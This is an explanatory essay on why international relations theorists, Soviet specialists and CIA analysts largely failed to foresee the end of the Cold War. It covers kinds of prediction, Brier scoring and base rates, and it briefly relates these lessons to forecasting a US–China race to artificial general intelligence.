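# What international relations theory's failure to foresee the end of the Cold War implies for forecasting AI geopolitics

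## What happened in 1985–1991, and what counts as a prediction?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to the end of the 1980s. They built large nuclear arsenals, led opposing alliances and backed opposite sides in wars elsewhere, but never went to war with each other. The rivalry ended within a few years and with little bloodshed. Nicholas Kitchen (2010) writes in *Understanding the End of the Cold War* that scholars of international relations (IR), the academic study of how states deal with one another, "almost universally failed to predict" this end. Many of them worked with grand theories, which explain the behaviour of states in general from a few principles, such as the distribution of power. How badly the failure reflects on those theories depends on which events their users should have foreseen, and on what counts as foreseeing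 them.

### The events

Mikhail Gorbachev became head of the Soviet Communist Party, and so leader of the country, in March 1985. He wanted to revive a stagnant economy and needed calmer relations with the West to do it. On 8 December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the first agreement to eliminate an entire class of US and Soviet nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000, roughly a tenth of the total, and withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return.

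Soviet power had kept communist governments in office across Eastern Europe since the 1940s, and Soviet-led troops had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop reform there. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union*, Gorbachev's decision to loosen control created an independent democratic momentum. In Poland, the opposition movement Solidarity won an election on 4 June 1989 and led a new government from August. East Germany opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November, and Czechoslovakia had a non-communist government a month later. Communist rule ended in serious violence only in Romania, where the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed on Christmas Day. East and West Germany united on 3 October 1990, and the united country stayed in NATO, the American-led alliance, after Gorbachev dropped his objections.

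Meanwhile, the Soviet republics demanded sovereignty and then independence. Soviet forces killed at least 15 people in Lithuania in January 1991. On 18 August communist hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, destroying both their authority and Gorbachev's. Ukraine voted for independence on 1 December, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to abolish the union. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December. The next day, a handful of deputies in the Soviet parliament approved a declaration recognising the break-up, according to Teaching American History's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991*.

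### Three outcomes under one name

Writers often use "the end of the Cold War" to cover at least three events: the end of the rivalry between the superpowers, the end of Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and the end of the Soviet state. Benjamin Fischer, a historian at the Central Intelligence Agency, separates the same three in *At Cold War's End*, the CIA's 1999 collection of declassified intelligence papers. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow at the time, also counts three events, which he calls "connected, but separate" in slides from the Gorbachev Foundation (2019), but he lists the Soviet Communist Party's loss of power at home instead of the loss of Eastern Europe. He dates the end of the Cold War to 1988–89, two years or more before the Soviet Union broke up.

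The American government also treated the outcomes differently. It negotiated the end of the rivalry but did not want the Soviet Union to disappear. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* summarizes a 2010 lecture in which Matlock said that Washington had hoped Gorbachev would hold the country, apart from the three Baltic republics, together as a voluntary federation.

Fischer ties the events more closely together. He can imagine a cold war without the Soviet Union but finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union without the Cold War, since the state had organised itself around confrontation. He argues that a successful coup in 1991 could have restarted the rivalry, so its end became irreversible only in the second half of that year. Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, found that theorists still disagreed about which of the events most needed explaining.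 The choice affects how a theory is judged, because someone who expected a weakening Soviet Union to make concessions on arms got something important right but had made no prediction about whether Ukraine would secede.

### Four schools of theory

Most of the theorists in this dispute belong to one of four schools that the political scientist Robert Jervis describes in *Theories of International Relations*.

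Realists hold that states are the main actors in world politics and that they care above all about power and security, because the world is dangerous and no higher authority protects them. Realists often disagree about policy, and Jervis points out that they were on both sides of the argument over Vietnam.

Neorealism, or structural realism, is the version of realism that Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979. It leaves human nature aside and holds that states must look after their own security because no authority stands above them, and that the distribution of power shapes what they do. Neorealists describe that distribution by its polarity, or number of great powers. A system can be unipolar (one), bipolar (two, as in the Cold War) or multipolar (several).

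Liberals trace a state's foreign policy to domestic interests and to the institutions that give some of those interests more say than others. They expect trade and democracy to make war less likely, and one branch adds that international institutions help states cooperate by showing which states keep their agreements.

Constructivists argue that states' interests depend on both material facts and shared ideas, including ideas about who counts as an enemy. In their view, leaders behave as realists expect partly because they have learned that states behave this way.

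Few users of any of the four expected a peaceful end to the Cold War.

### Kinds of prediction

Critics and defenders of these schools tend to use "prediction" for several kinds of claim. The clearest dated examples come from American intelligence analysts, who wrote for policymakers. The CIA chose which papers to publish in its collection, and Fischer defends the analysts' record in his preface, so the examples illustrate the kinds of claim but are not a fair measure of how often the analysts were right.

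A point prediction is a statement that something will or will not happen. In March 1988, US intelligence agencies forecast that Najibullah's Soviet-backed government in Afghanistan would not survive the Soviet withdrawal, even with continued Soviet aid. The last Soviet soldiers left in February 1989, but Najibullah stayed in power until 1992. In their next estimate on Afghanistan, the agencies admitted the mistake in a footnote on the first page. The main advantage of a point prediction is that nobody can dispute a failure like this one.

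In November 1990, US intelligence agencies set out four scenarios for the Soviet Union over the coming year, in an estimate that the CIA later declassified. They gave close to even odds to "deterioration short of anarchy", and 1 in 5 or less to each of anarchy, military intervention and a recovery. They put the chance of a coup "much lower" than 1 in 5. Nine months later, hardliners attempted a coup. This does not show that the analysts were wrong, since unlikely things do happen, and "much lower" might mean 10% or 2%. The deadline matters as well. The same analysts judged that Gorbachev would probably still be president a year later, and he was, but he resigned a few weeks after that.

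A conditional forecast is a claim about what will follow if something else happens first. In April 1991 CIA analysts described the circumstances in which Soviet hard-liners might try to retake control, and judged that a coup would probably fail. The hard-liners attempted a coup in August, and it failed. If they had never tried, the forecast would have been neither right nor wrong. Many claims in IR theory are also conditional, because theorists say what to expect as long as the distribution of power stays the same. Critics misread such claims when they treat them as unconditional predictions about 1989. Still, these claims are of little use to policymakers for planning if theorists never say how likely the condition is to hold.

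Anyone who explains an event afterward already knows the result. William Wohlforth, a realist, argues that the Soviet Union retreated because it was declining relative to the United States and its allies. Deudney and Ikenberry report that on this view the outcome is not even surprising. Wohlforth may well be right, but other scholars explain the same retreat by Reagan's policies, the shared danger of nuclear war, the failures of the socialist economy or Gorbachev's ideas, and Deudney and Ikenberry saw no consensus after twenty years. When so many explanations fit one event, fitting it is weak evidence for any of them. Kitchen reports that Wohlforth himself scolded fellow realists for thinking realism was undamaged just because a realist explanation was possible.

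### Scoring a probability

A probability is the easiest of these forms to assess fairly over many cases, but doing so requires a few terms. The base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 20 out of 100 comparable governments fell within a year, the base rate is 20%. The comparable cases are called the reference class, and the base rate can change a lot depending on who picks them. The economist Vladimir Kantorovich, whom Fischer quotes, objects to purely economic explanations of the Soviet collapse because poor economic performance is common while "the peacetime collapse of a political system is quite rare". This is a base-rate argument, with badly performing economies as the reference class. Break-up looks less strange if the Soviet Union is compared with the Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires instead, although both fell apart after losing a war.

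Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, someone who gives every country the base rate will be well calibrated but will never identify the country that is in trouble.

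The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

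Someone who always says 50% therefore scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecaster who does worse than that over many questions would have done better by always saying 50%. (Some researchers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

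Suppose that 10 of 100 countries will have a coup this year. A forecaster who gives every country a 10% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.09. A better-informed forecaster gives a 40% chance to 20 unstable countries, 8 of which have coups, and a 2.5% chance to the other 80, 2 of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better (lower) average score of 0.0675 by discriminating between countries at higher and lower risk.

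The method has a limit when events are rare. A forecaster who said at the start of every year from 1950 to 1991 that there was no chance of the Soviet Union dissolving that year would have been right 41 times and wrong once, for an average score of about 0.024, which looks very good. A forecaster who said 20% every year would have done better in 1991, scoring 0.64 against 1, but would have averaged about 0.054 over the whole period. The average counts 1991 as one year among 42, though it mattered far more to policymakers than the others. A critic who looks only at 1991 ignores the 41 correct forecasts, though those were easy.

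### Why the question now concerns AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply these same theories to the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. They warn of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind, and of preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) model deterrence between AI powers on the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. There are no past AGI races from which to calculate a base rate, so forecasts about one rely more on theory than forecasts about coups do. Rendall and colleagues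 concede that the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict, and they give reasons to doubt that preventive war would occur, including that both countries have nuclear weapons.

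## What did international relations theories and Soviet experts expect before 1989?

Before 1989, IR theorists who studied the Cold War mostly asked why it had not become a third world war, and far fewer asked how it might end without one. Kenneth Waltz's neorealism, which framed the discussion in the 1980s, addressed the first question. Its implications for the end of the rivalry have to be inferred from his argument.

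### Waltz's case for a two-power world

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, gave four reasons why two great powers should keep the peace better than several. Neither superpower could ignore events in any region. They competed in everything from missiles to economic growth, so neither could fall far behind unnoticed. Frequent crises kept both alert. And both were strong enough to absorb losses without a general war, as the United States had done after the communist victory in China. Deutsch and Singer (1964) took the opposite view, that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many, and described it as widely accepted.

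Waltz made his argument part of a general theory in his 1979 book, *Theory of International Politics*, and restated it in 1988 in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. He starts from anarchy, by which he means the lack of any authority above states, and the security dilemma it creates. These lead to rivalry even if no government wants power for its own sake. Waltz deliberately leaves out differences between governments, economies and ideologies because states of every kind have fought wars.

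With five or so great powers, each depends on its allies. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because it needed its partner, and Russia was similarly tied to France. Leaders can also persuade themselves that their opponents will not unite, as Hitler did. With only two great powers, allies matter much less. The United States could oppose Britain and France over their attack on Egypt in 1956, and put financial pressure on Britain, without endangering itself. Each superpower also knows where the danger lies and reacts to every move the other makes. Its typical mistake is to overreact, which Waltz thought much less dangerous than miscalculation, since at worst it wastes money on weapons and leads to limited wars.

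Waltz attributed the peace to bipolarity and, in large part, to nuclear weapons, because a government can sensibly attack a nuclear power only if it is sure of success. He put the probability of major war between nuclear states close to zero. But he expected the rivalry to continue under bipolarity, writing that the Cold War "will last as long as that structure endures". Later that year Gorbachev announced his one-sided troop cuts.

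This forecast is conditional on the world having two great powers. On Waltz's account, the rivalry could end if a third state joined them, which he had thought unlikely for a long time, or if one of the two dropped out. He gave no date or probability for either, and his theory could not have been used to predict that the Soviet Union was about to drop out, because it left out the internal condition of states. Whether the forecast was right depends on when the Cold War ended. If it ended in 1988–89, as Ambassador Matlock holds, both superpowers still existed and Waltz was wrong. If it ended with the Soviet state in 1991, he was right, but his forecast had given readers no advance notice of the Soviet collapse.

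### The long peace and the spheres of influence

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the peace in a 1986 essay, "The Long Peace". International Policy Digest quotes his judgement that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century. Gaddis agreed with Waltz about bipolarity and added other causes, including satellites that let each side count the other's missiles and a body of unwritten rules. Under these rules, each superpower respected the other's sphere of influence, avoided direct combat and did not try to overthrow the other's leaders. In a passage that History News Network quotes, he wrote that the postwar nations had "lucked into" a system that served order, if not justice, because it rested on the realities of power.

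Gaddis was explaining the past and made no forecast, but his essay gave readers little reason to expect the events of 1989. One of the rules he credited with keeping the peace was that each side left the other's sphere alone, and in 1989 the Soviet Union gave up its own. Six years after the essay, Gaddis became the best-known critic of theorists who had failed to forecast the end of the Cold War.

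Many realists doubted that a great power would retreat peacefully. E. H. Carr, whose 1939 book did much to found modern realism, held that important political change between states normally required at least the threat of war. Soviet behaviour supported this view, as Soviet troops put down revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The wider historical record was more mixed, since Britain gave up most of its empire after 1945 without fighting a rival great power for it. Realism also allowed for peaceful retreat. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, recalls that Carr himself wrote of "rational and peaceful" adjustment when the balance of power shifts. Realists before 1989 could therefore have supported either expectation, but few said which one applied to Moscow.

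The political scientist John Mueller made a different conditional forecast while the Soviet Union still existed. Katz's *The Decline Of Soviet Power* quotes him as writing that the Cold War might evaporate if the Soviet Union began to act like an ordinary great power instead of the carrier of a universal ideology. In Mueller's forecast, a change of ideas could end the Cold War with two superpowers still in place, which Waltz's theory did not allow for. The forecast fits the years from 1987 to 1989 quite well, although Mueller, too, attached no probability to it in that passage.

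### Four writers who came closer

George Kennan, an American diplomat, published "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" in 1947. He thought that Soviet rule depended on the unity of the Communist Party, that the population was exhausted and the economy lopsided, and that the transfer of power after Stalin would strain the system. If the West contained Soviet expansion for ten to fifteen years, he argued, the pressure should lead to "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". His forecast included a mechanism, a rough period and, because he called the possibility of internal decay strong, a rough probability.

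Both of Kennan's outcomes occurred, mellowing first and then break-up, but about thirty years late. The transfer of power after Stalin's death in 1953, which he had stressed heavily, passed without disaster. He was not alone in overestimating the danger of the succession. Garthoff, in *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*, describes a CIA assessment from January 1948 that rivalry among Stalin's heirs could, if enough else went wrong, bring "the rapid disintegration of the Soviet regime". Kennan did not treat the events of 1991 as a vindication. Aron, in *The Truth About The Soviet Union*, quotes his later remark that he could hardly think of any event in modern international affairs "more strange and startling".

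Aron writes that Soviet dissidents missed the collapse too, with one exception. The exception is probably Andrei Amalrik, a historian whose essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* appeared in the West in 1970. Amalrik argued that the bureaucracy wanted only to preserve itself and could no longer reform, and that the middle class was too passive to replace it. He expected a long war with China, starting between 1975 and 1980, to expose this weakness. Eastern Europe would then break away, Germany would reunite, and the non-Russian republics would secede.

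Amalrik's list of consequences is very close to what happened. But the war with China that he thought would trigger them never came, and he expected far more bloodshed than there was. His date of 1984 was seven years too early, though he chose it partly to echo George Orwell's novel. He gave no probability. It is hard to say how much credit he should get, because a forecaster who is right about the outcome and wrong about the cause may have understood the system's weakness or may have been lucky.

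In *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall", 1976), Emmanuel Todd, a French historian in his mid-twenties, used statistics to predict that the Soviet system would crumble or collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years. He noticed that infant mortality had risen from about 23 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to about 28 in 1974, and that the authorities then stopped publishing the figure. He reasoned that an industrial country with rising infant mortality is in serious trouble, whatever its official output. The system collapsed fifteen years after the book appeared, but his range ran from 1986 to 2006, so any collapse was likely to fall within it. Some demographers have since argued that part of the rise in infant mortality came from better registration of deaths in Central Asia, which would make the indicator weaker than Todd thought.

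The American sociologist Randall Collins had the most explicit theory, which he presented in 1980 and published in 1986 as "The Future Decline of the Russian Empire". Collins had studied how states gained and lost territory over many centuries. In his model, a state with more people and wealth than its neighbours tends to expand, and so does a state on the edge of a region, because it has enemies on fewer sides. Expansion eventually destroys both advantages. The state acquires new borders and new enemies, its garrisons cost more the further they are from home, and the expense drains the treasury until the government breaks down.

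Collins argued that the Soviet Union had reached this stage, with NATO on one side, China on another, and less wealth than its opponents combined. He expected the loss of Eastern Europe to set off further losses, and thought the state could readily split along the borders of its ethnic republics, which already had their own governments on paper. Events in 1989–91 followed roughly this course, and Kitchen counts Collins among the few scholars who nearly predicted how the Cold War would end. He was wrong about the speed, because he expected the process to take decades. He also gave no probability. But his model was easier to test than the other three arguments, because he drew it from the history of other empires. A sceptic in 1986 could have checked it against that history without waiting to see what happened to the Soviet Union.

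### The forecasts nobody remembers

All four writers named a mechanism, but none gave a numerical probability, and their time frames ranged from a single year to several decades. They are also a poor sample, because they are the ones people remembered after 1991. Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, notes that some specialists had long believed the Soviet system was inherently unstable, but that hardly any would say when it might fall. In 1978 the French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse identified the fast-growing Muslim population of Central Asia as a grave threat to the union, but the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave.

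Failed forecasts have to be counted to judge whether a correct one showed skill. Suppose that one writer had announced in 1917, and another every ten years after that, that the Soviet regime would certainly fall within a decade. The last of these eight forecasts, in 1987, would have come true without any skill, and readers after 1991 would have remembered only that one. Together, the eight would have averaged a Brier score of 0.875, against 0.125 for somebody who answered "no" every time (lower is better). Nobody kept such a list of real forecasts as they appeared, so it is impossible to say how far Amalrik or Todd beat chance.

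People can also misremember a cautious book as a successful forecast. The historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, published in January 1988, argued that great powers tend to take on more commitments than their economies can support. The subheading of Kennedy's 2023 article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, credited the book with having foreseen the Soviet collapse. But in the book, after listing Soviet weaknesses, Kennedy warned readers against "jumping to the opposite conclusion" that the state was unlikely to survive for very long (quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's blog review, *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*). Kennedy recalls in the 2023 article that the Soviet Union "still appeared secure" when the book came out. Readers at the time thought the overstretched power was the United States.

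### What the CIA told presidents

American intelligence analysts worked under stricter conditions than any of these writers because they had to put dated judgements on paper, many of which the government later published. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan led the accusations that they had failed. *The CIA Vindicated*, a 1995 defence of the agency in *The National Interest*, opens with his verdict that the CIA failed in its "single, overriding defining mission" of charting the course of Soviet affairs. Moynihan wanted to abolish the agency and divide its work between the State and Defense departments. He had some standing as a critic because he had suggested in 1980 that the break-up of the Soviet empire might be the defining event of the decade. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote in 1991 that he had never heard the agency suggest that many Soviet citizens saw a systemic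 economic problem.

Berkowitz, who wrote the 1995 defence with the researcher Jeffrey Richelson, once worked for the CIA, but he bases his argument on documents. He says the analysts' job was to notice the long economic decline, identify developments that could turn it into a political crisis, and warn when the crisis was near.

Berkowitz has a good case on the economy. In July 1977, under Turner, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union could no longer get the growth it needed by adding ever more labour and capital. The National Interest quotes a 1985 estimate, prepared jointly by the intelligence agencies, that average annual growth fell from 5.3% in the late 1960s to 3.7% in the early 1970s, 2.6% in the late 1970s and 1.6% in the last years of Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982. The main dispute inside the government was about what the slowdown meant. The CIA thought it might hold back the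 Soviet military build-up, while the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency took the continuing build-up as a sign of how much strain Moscow could bear. Berkowitz's evidence concerns the growth trend, but critics also objected to the CIA's figures for the size of the Soviet economy, which many economists came to regard as far too high.

Slow growth was also a poor predictor of collapse. Aron points out that Soviet output still grew by an average of 1.9% a year from 1981 to 1985, and that the budget deficit was under 2% of output in 1985 and stayed below 9% through 1989. Many governments have survived worse, as the Soviet government itself had. Anyone forecasting from the economy alone would have been right to give collapse a low probability. Berkowitz similarly argues that collapse was not inevitable in the late 1970s, because a harsher ruler could have kept the state going for another decade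 or more, and a more flexible one might have followed something like China's path.

The record is weaker on politics. The table compares some of the main judgements with what followed. The 1985 and 1991 judgements come from Berkowitz, and the others from the CIA's own collection.

| Date | Judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Domestic troubles would not threaten the Party's control, or the economy with collapse, in the next five years or "for the foreseeable future" | The Party gave up its legal monopoly of power in March 1990 |
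| November 1988 | Moscow would prefer mutual troop cuts in Europe, and a deal could take years | Gorbachev announced one-sided cuts the next month |
| December 1988 | Economic reform would almost certainly bring no marked improvement within five years | The economy went into a tailspin |
| April 1989 | The Soviet Union would remain an adversary for the foreseeable future | Moscow let its allied governments in Eastern Europe fall within months |
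| April 1991 | A coup by "reactionary leaders" was one possible outcome | Hard-liners attempted a coup in August |

Berkowitz says that the 1985 estimate looked five years ahead and that the collapse came just after that. This is generous, since the drafters extended their reassurance to the foreseeable future, and the Party lost its monopoly on power within the five years. In the rest of the table, the analysts did well on the economy and, by 1991, on the danger of a coup. They did badly at predicting how much Gorbachev would concede abroad, as did IR theorists. Soviet acceptance of a united Germany inside NATO came so suddenly that Fischer, the CIA historian, found no mention of it in any of the estimates. He adds that analysts often foresaw an event but expected it to take longer, and that their most pessimistic forecasts, of widespread famine and civil war, did not come true.

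The failure to foresee the end of the Cold War was partly institutional. In late 1988 Douglas MacEachin, head of Soviet analysis at the CIA, told Congress that the agency had never really studied the Soviet Union as a political system in which pressure for transformation might be building. If it had, he said, "people would have been calling for my head", and he would not have published the study. He added that anyone who had predicted Gorbachev's cut of 500,000 troops a week before it was announced would have seemed crazy. The political scientist J. David Singer argues that the general failure to anticipate the end of the Cold War prolonged the arms race by at least five years and created further occasions for nuclear war. His argument assumes that leaders would have acted on a better forecast. Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, distrusted Gorbachev's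 motives even after the cuts, and feared that he was more dangerous than his predecessors because he was more appealing.

Berkowitz claims that by the spring of 1989 the agencies were telling leaders that the Soviet situation was essentially beyond repair. The passage he quotes is milder. Its drafters wrote that "in the extreme" Gorbachev's policies could threaten the stability of the system, and that the elite's anger could lead to a coup, his legal removal or his assassination. Fischer describes the April 1989 estimate as sanguine about Gorbachev's survival. A policymaker reading "could" had no way to tell whether the analysts meant a 5% or a 40% chance.

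The warnings of 1991 were much sharper. In April the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis sent leaders a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron". The office's director described an economy in a downward spiral, with inflation at about 20% at the end of 1990 and likely to at least double, and a "war of laws" between the central government and the republics. He wrote that "explosive events have become increasingly possible", including the assassination of Gorbachev or of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader, and a coup by hard-liners who believed it was their last chance, but he did not say when these might happen.

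The likely date of a coup became clearer in August. Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty on the 20th that would hand much of Moscow's power to the republics, and the CIA warned that hard-liners who wanted to stop it would have to act before then. On 17 August Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, gave Bush a daily brief warning that "the danger is growing that hardliners will precipitate large-scale violence". The coup began the next day. In his memoirs Gates treats the brief as a warning of a strong chance of action within days. Bush remembered the same brief but wrote that they had "no specific information on what might happen or when". Berkowitz thinks only a source among the plotters could have provided that information, and Gorbachev did not have such a source either.

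## Why did the theories miss it, and what did the field conclude?

IR scholars have argued about this failure since the early 1990s. In *Reality Check*, Wohlforth (1998) reviewed the first wave of the debate and found three positions. Some scholars thought the surprise discredited how the whole field did research. Some thought it should shift confidence from certain theories to others. The rest thought it had little or no bearing on theory.

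One event is only limited evidence against a theory about tendencies, and its weight depends on how unlikely the theory's users thought the event was. Suppose that users of one theory would have given a peaceful end to the Cold War by 1991 a 2% chance, and users of a rival theory a 20% chance. When it happened, the odds in favour of the rival theory should have risen tenfold. If the figures had been 5% and 6%, scholars would have learned almost nothing about which theory was better. But nobody had written down such figures before 1989. Wohlforth similarly complained that scholars so rarely spelled out what evidence their arguments implied that the mass of new documents could not advance the debate. Scholars did offer explanations of why the field had missed the event, and these lead to very different views of what theorists can hope to foresee.

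### Gaddis and the scientific ambition

Gaddis, whose essay on the long peace had given readers little reason to expect the events of 1989, published the broadest attack in the winter of 1992–93. He criticized the ambition, strongest in American universities, to study world politics as a science. He judged it by scientists' own standard, citing the realist Hans Morgenthau and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had both written that a good theory should yield predictions.

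In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, Singer lists the approaches that Gaddis criticised. Behaviouralists collect data on wars and disputes and look for regularities. Structuralists such as Waltz reason from the distribution of power. Evolutionary theorists look for long trends and cycles. Gaddis found that all of them had failed to foresee the end of the Cold War, and concluded that the scientific approach forecast no better than the older methods it had set out to replace. He advised scholars to make more use of narrative, analogy and imagination, as historians do.

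He sometimes overstated his case. Ray and Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, quote a 1992 newspaper article in which he wrote that the Soviet Union had willingly surrendered its power, which he said IR theorists had insisted "could never happen". Few theorists had gone that far. Carr had allowed for peaceful adjustment, and Waltz's prediction about how long the Cold War would last was conditional.

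The political scientist Ted Hopf replied to Gaddis in 1993 that the discipline had asked the wrong questions. On this view, scholars had spent decades on why the superpowers stayed at peace and very little time on how their rivalry might end, so they failed because they neglected the question, and their failure is weak evidence about the limits of scientific method.

Singer, a founder of quantitative research on war, makes a similar criticism of his own colleagues. He suspects that most articles in the more rigorous journals looked for patterns across many states and a century or more of history, and that few researchers were working on Soviet foreign policy. For years he and others talked about studying how armed rivalries since 1815 had wound down, but none of them seriously started. A forecaster in 1985 could have used that study as a reference class for the Cold War, to estimate how often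 such rivalries ended without a war.

Hopf's defence is weaker than it looks, because theories also influence which questions scholars think are worth asking. John Mueller, whose conditional forecast came closer than most, told Ray and Russett in 1994 that realism had had a "blinding or at least blinkering" effect. He thought it had led people to concentrate on the wrong things for decades and to ignore domestic politics. If he is right, realism partly caused the neglect that Hopf described.

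Singer also doubts that prediction is the right test. Ptolemy's followers put the earth at the centre of the universe and still predicted the movements of the planets well enough for practical purposes. Singer thinks a good explanation is harder to produce than an accurate forecast. A theory could therefore fail Gaddis's test and still explain a good deal, though it would give a government little help in planning.

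Gaddis's own views were less settled than his article suggests. In 1987 he asked whether the spread of democracy inside the Soviet Union might end the Cold War, and added, "Stranger things have happened." In February 1995 he wrote to Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds mathematical models of bargaining and had run what amounted to a simulation of the Cold War. In the simulation, a system that looked robust broke down because one side suddenly adopted the other's point of view. Gaddis called this an important advance and said it was getting closer to how historians think. He seems to have objected to one style of science more than to science in general. But the simulation was run after the Cold War ended, so it is not evidence that the modellers could have forecast that outcome.

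### Lebow, Wohlforth and the quarrel over realism

Richard Ned Lebow blamed realism, whose most fundamental claim he took to be that states act to preserve their territory. But Gorbachev abandoned Eastern Europe's communist governments knowing that this put the whole Soviet empire in question, and the demands for independence that followed ended the Soviet state. Lebow also argued that leaders can change conditions that realists treat as fixed. Fear of the consequences of anarchy had pushed the democratic industrial countries to build a community whose members do not expect to fight one another. He took this community and the end of the Cold War as evidence that states can escape the security dilemma.

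Rey Koslowski and Friedrich Kratochwil made a constructivist version of the argument, in which the international system consists partly of rules that states maintain by following them, such as the Soviet Union's claimed right to intervene in allied countries. When Gorbachev dropped that claim and East Europeans changed their own governments, the rules changed, and so did the system, without a war between great powers.

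Kenneth Oye, writing in the same 1995 book as Lebow, thought the end of the Cold War could not test realism. He called realism "underidentified", meaning roughly that its principles do not determine what its users should expect. Lebow and Oye cannot both be right about the same version of realism, because the Soviet retreat refutes a theory that ruled it out but cannot test one that fits any outcome. Part of the trouble is that realism has so many versions. Mueller's mocking list of them for Ray and Russett included "neo", "structural", "crypto" and "last-ditch".

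Wohlforth replied for the realists in a 1994–95 article, arguing that relative decline led Moscow to retreat. He admitted that realists cannot derive one definite outcome from their theories, but held that the alternatives "suffer from similar or worse indeterminacy" and explain less.

Ray and Russett reject Wohlforth's explanation. They point out that most realists, as Wohlforth admits, would have expected the Cold War to end violently, perhaps especially if one side's power changed dramatically. They also note that Soviet power arguably fell only after the Cold War was over, while political reform in Moscow more clearly came before it ended. And Wohlforth offered his explanation after the result was known.

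The objection about timing depends on what counts as power. The Soviet army and nuclear arsenal were still enormous in 1988. But economic growth had been slowing since the early 1970s, so well before the retreat Soviet leaders had reason to think they were falling behind. Wohlforth's argument is stronger on this point.

The charge that he fitted his explanation to events afterwards is harder to answer. Realists did have a precedent in Britain's withdrawal from its colonies, which David Sanders explained in realist terms in 1990. But Sanders was also writing long after the event. He also stressed that a retreating power should leave territory to its most trustworthy ally, which Moscow did not manage to do.

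In *No one loves a realist explanation*, Wohlforth (2011) re-examined his 1994 argument and concluded that it had stood up to the new evidence, even though almost all scholars of the Cold War's end dismiss or denounce realist explanations. He was assessing his own argument, but the test was a real one, since in 1994 he could not have known what later documents would contain. However, it tested only an explanation of the past. A realist in 1985 who accepted everything Wohlforth later wrote would have known that a declining power may retreat, or may start a preventive war while it still can. To make a forecast, the realist would also have needed a probability for each response, which Wohlforth's theory does not provide.

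### What the Soviet specialists believed

In *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Cox (2009) attributes the error to Western students of the Soviet system, without defending or attacking realism. They held many complicated theories about the Soviet Union as a living alternative to market capitalism. With one or two exceptions, these theories led them to conclude that the system would probably endure whatever its problems.

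If Cox is right, IR theorists were working from bad information. A neorealist who knew in 1985 that one of the two superpowers was likely to disintegrate could have inferred from Waltz's theory that the Cold War would end too. But most specialists would have said that disintegration was unlikely.

Singer blames the specialists' incentives. Foundations, government agencies and journalists rewarded scholars who accepted the conventional picture of a monolithic and expanding enemy, and younger scholars who needed grants and jobs learned to conform. He gives his own mistake as an example. Some people were already asking the right question in 1985, when the organisers of a Geneva conference on "Post-Soviet Russia" invited him. He and several colleagues declined because the Unification Church (the Moonies) sponsored it and many ardent cold warriors supported it. When he read the conference's four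 volumes of papers, he found them serious and responsible, and wrote that he owed the organisers an apology.

But better information might not have been enough. The CIA described the economic slowdown well in 1977, but in 1985 the intelligence agencies still judged the Party's control to be secure. Cox himself concludes that few analysts could have predicted what happened.

### Kuran on hidden opinions

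Before the communist governments fell, the economist Timur Kuran had developed a theory of why even well-informed people fail to foresee revolutions. He presented it in March 1988 and published it in April 1989.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) begins with revolutions that surprised their own participants. Early in 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977 the CIA described Iran as an island of stability, and the shah went into exile 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. All these people had good information, and several had a lot to lose by being wrong.

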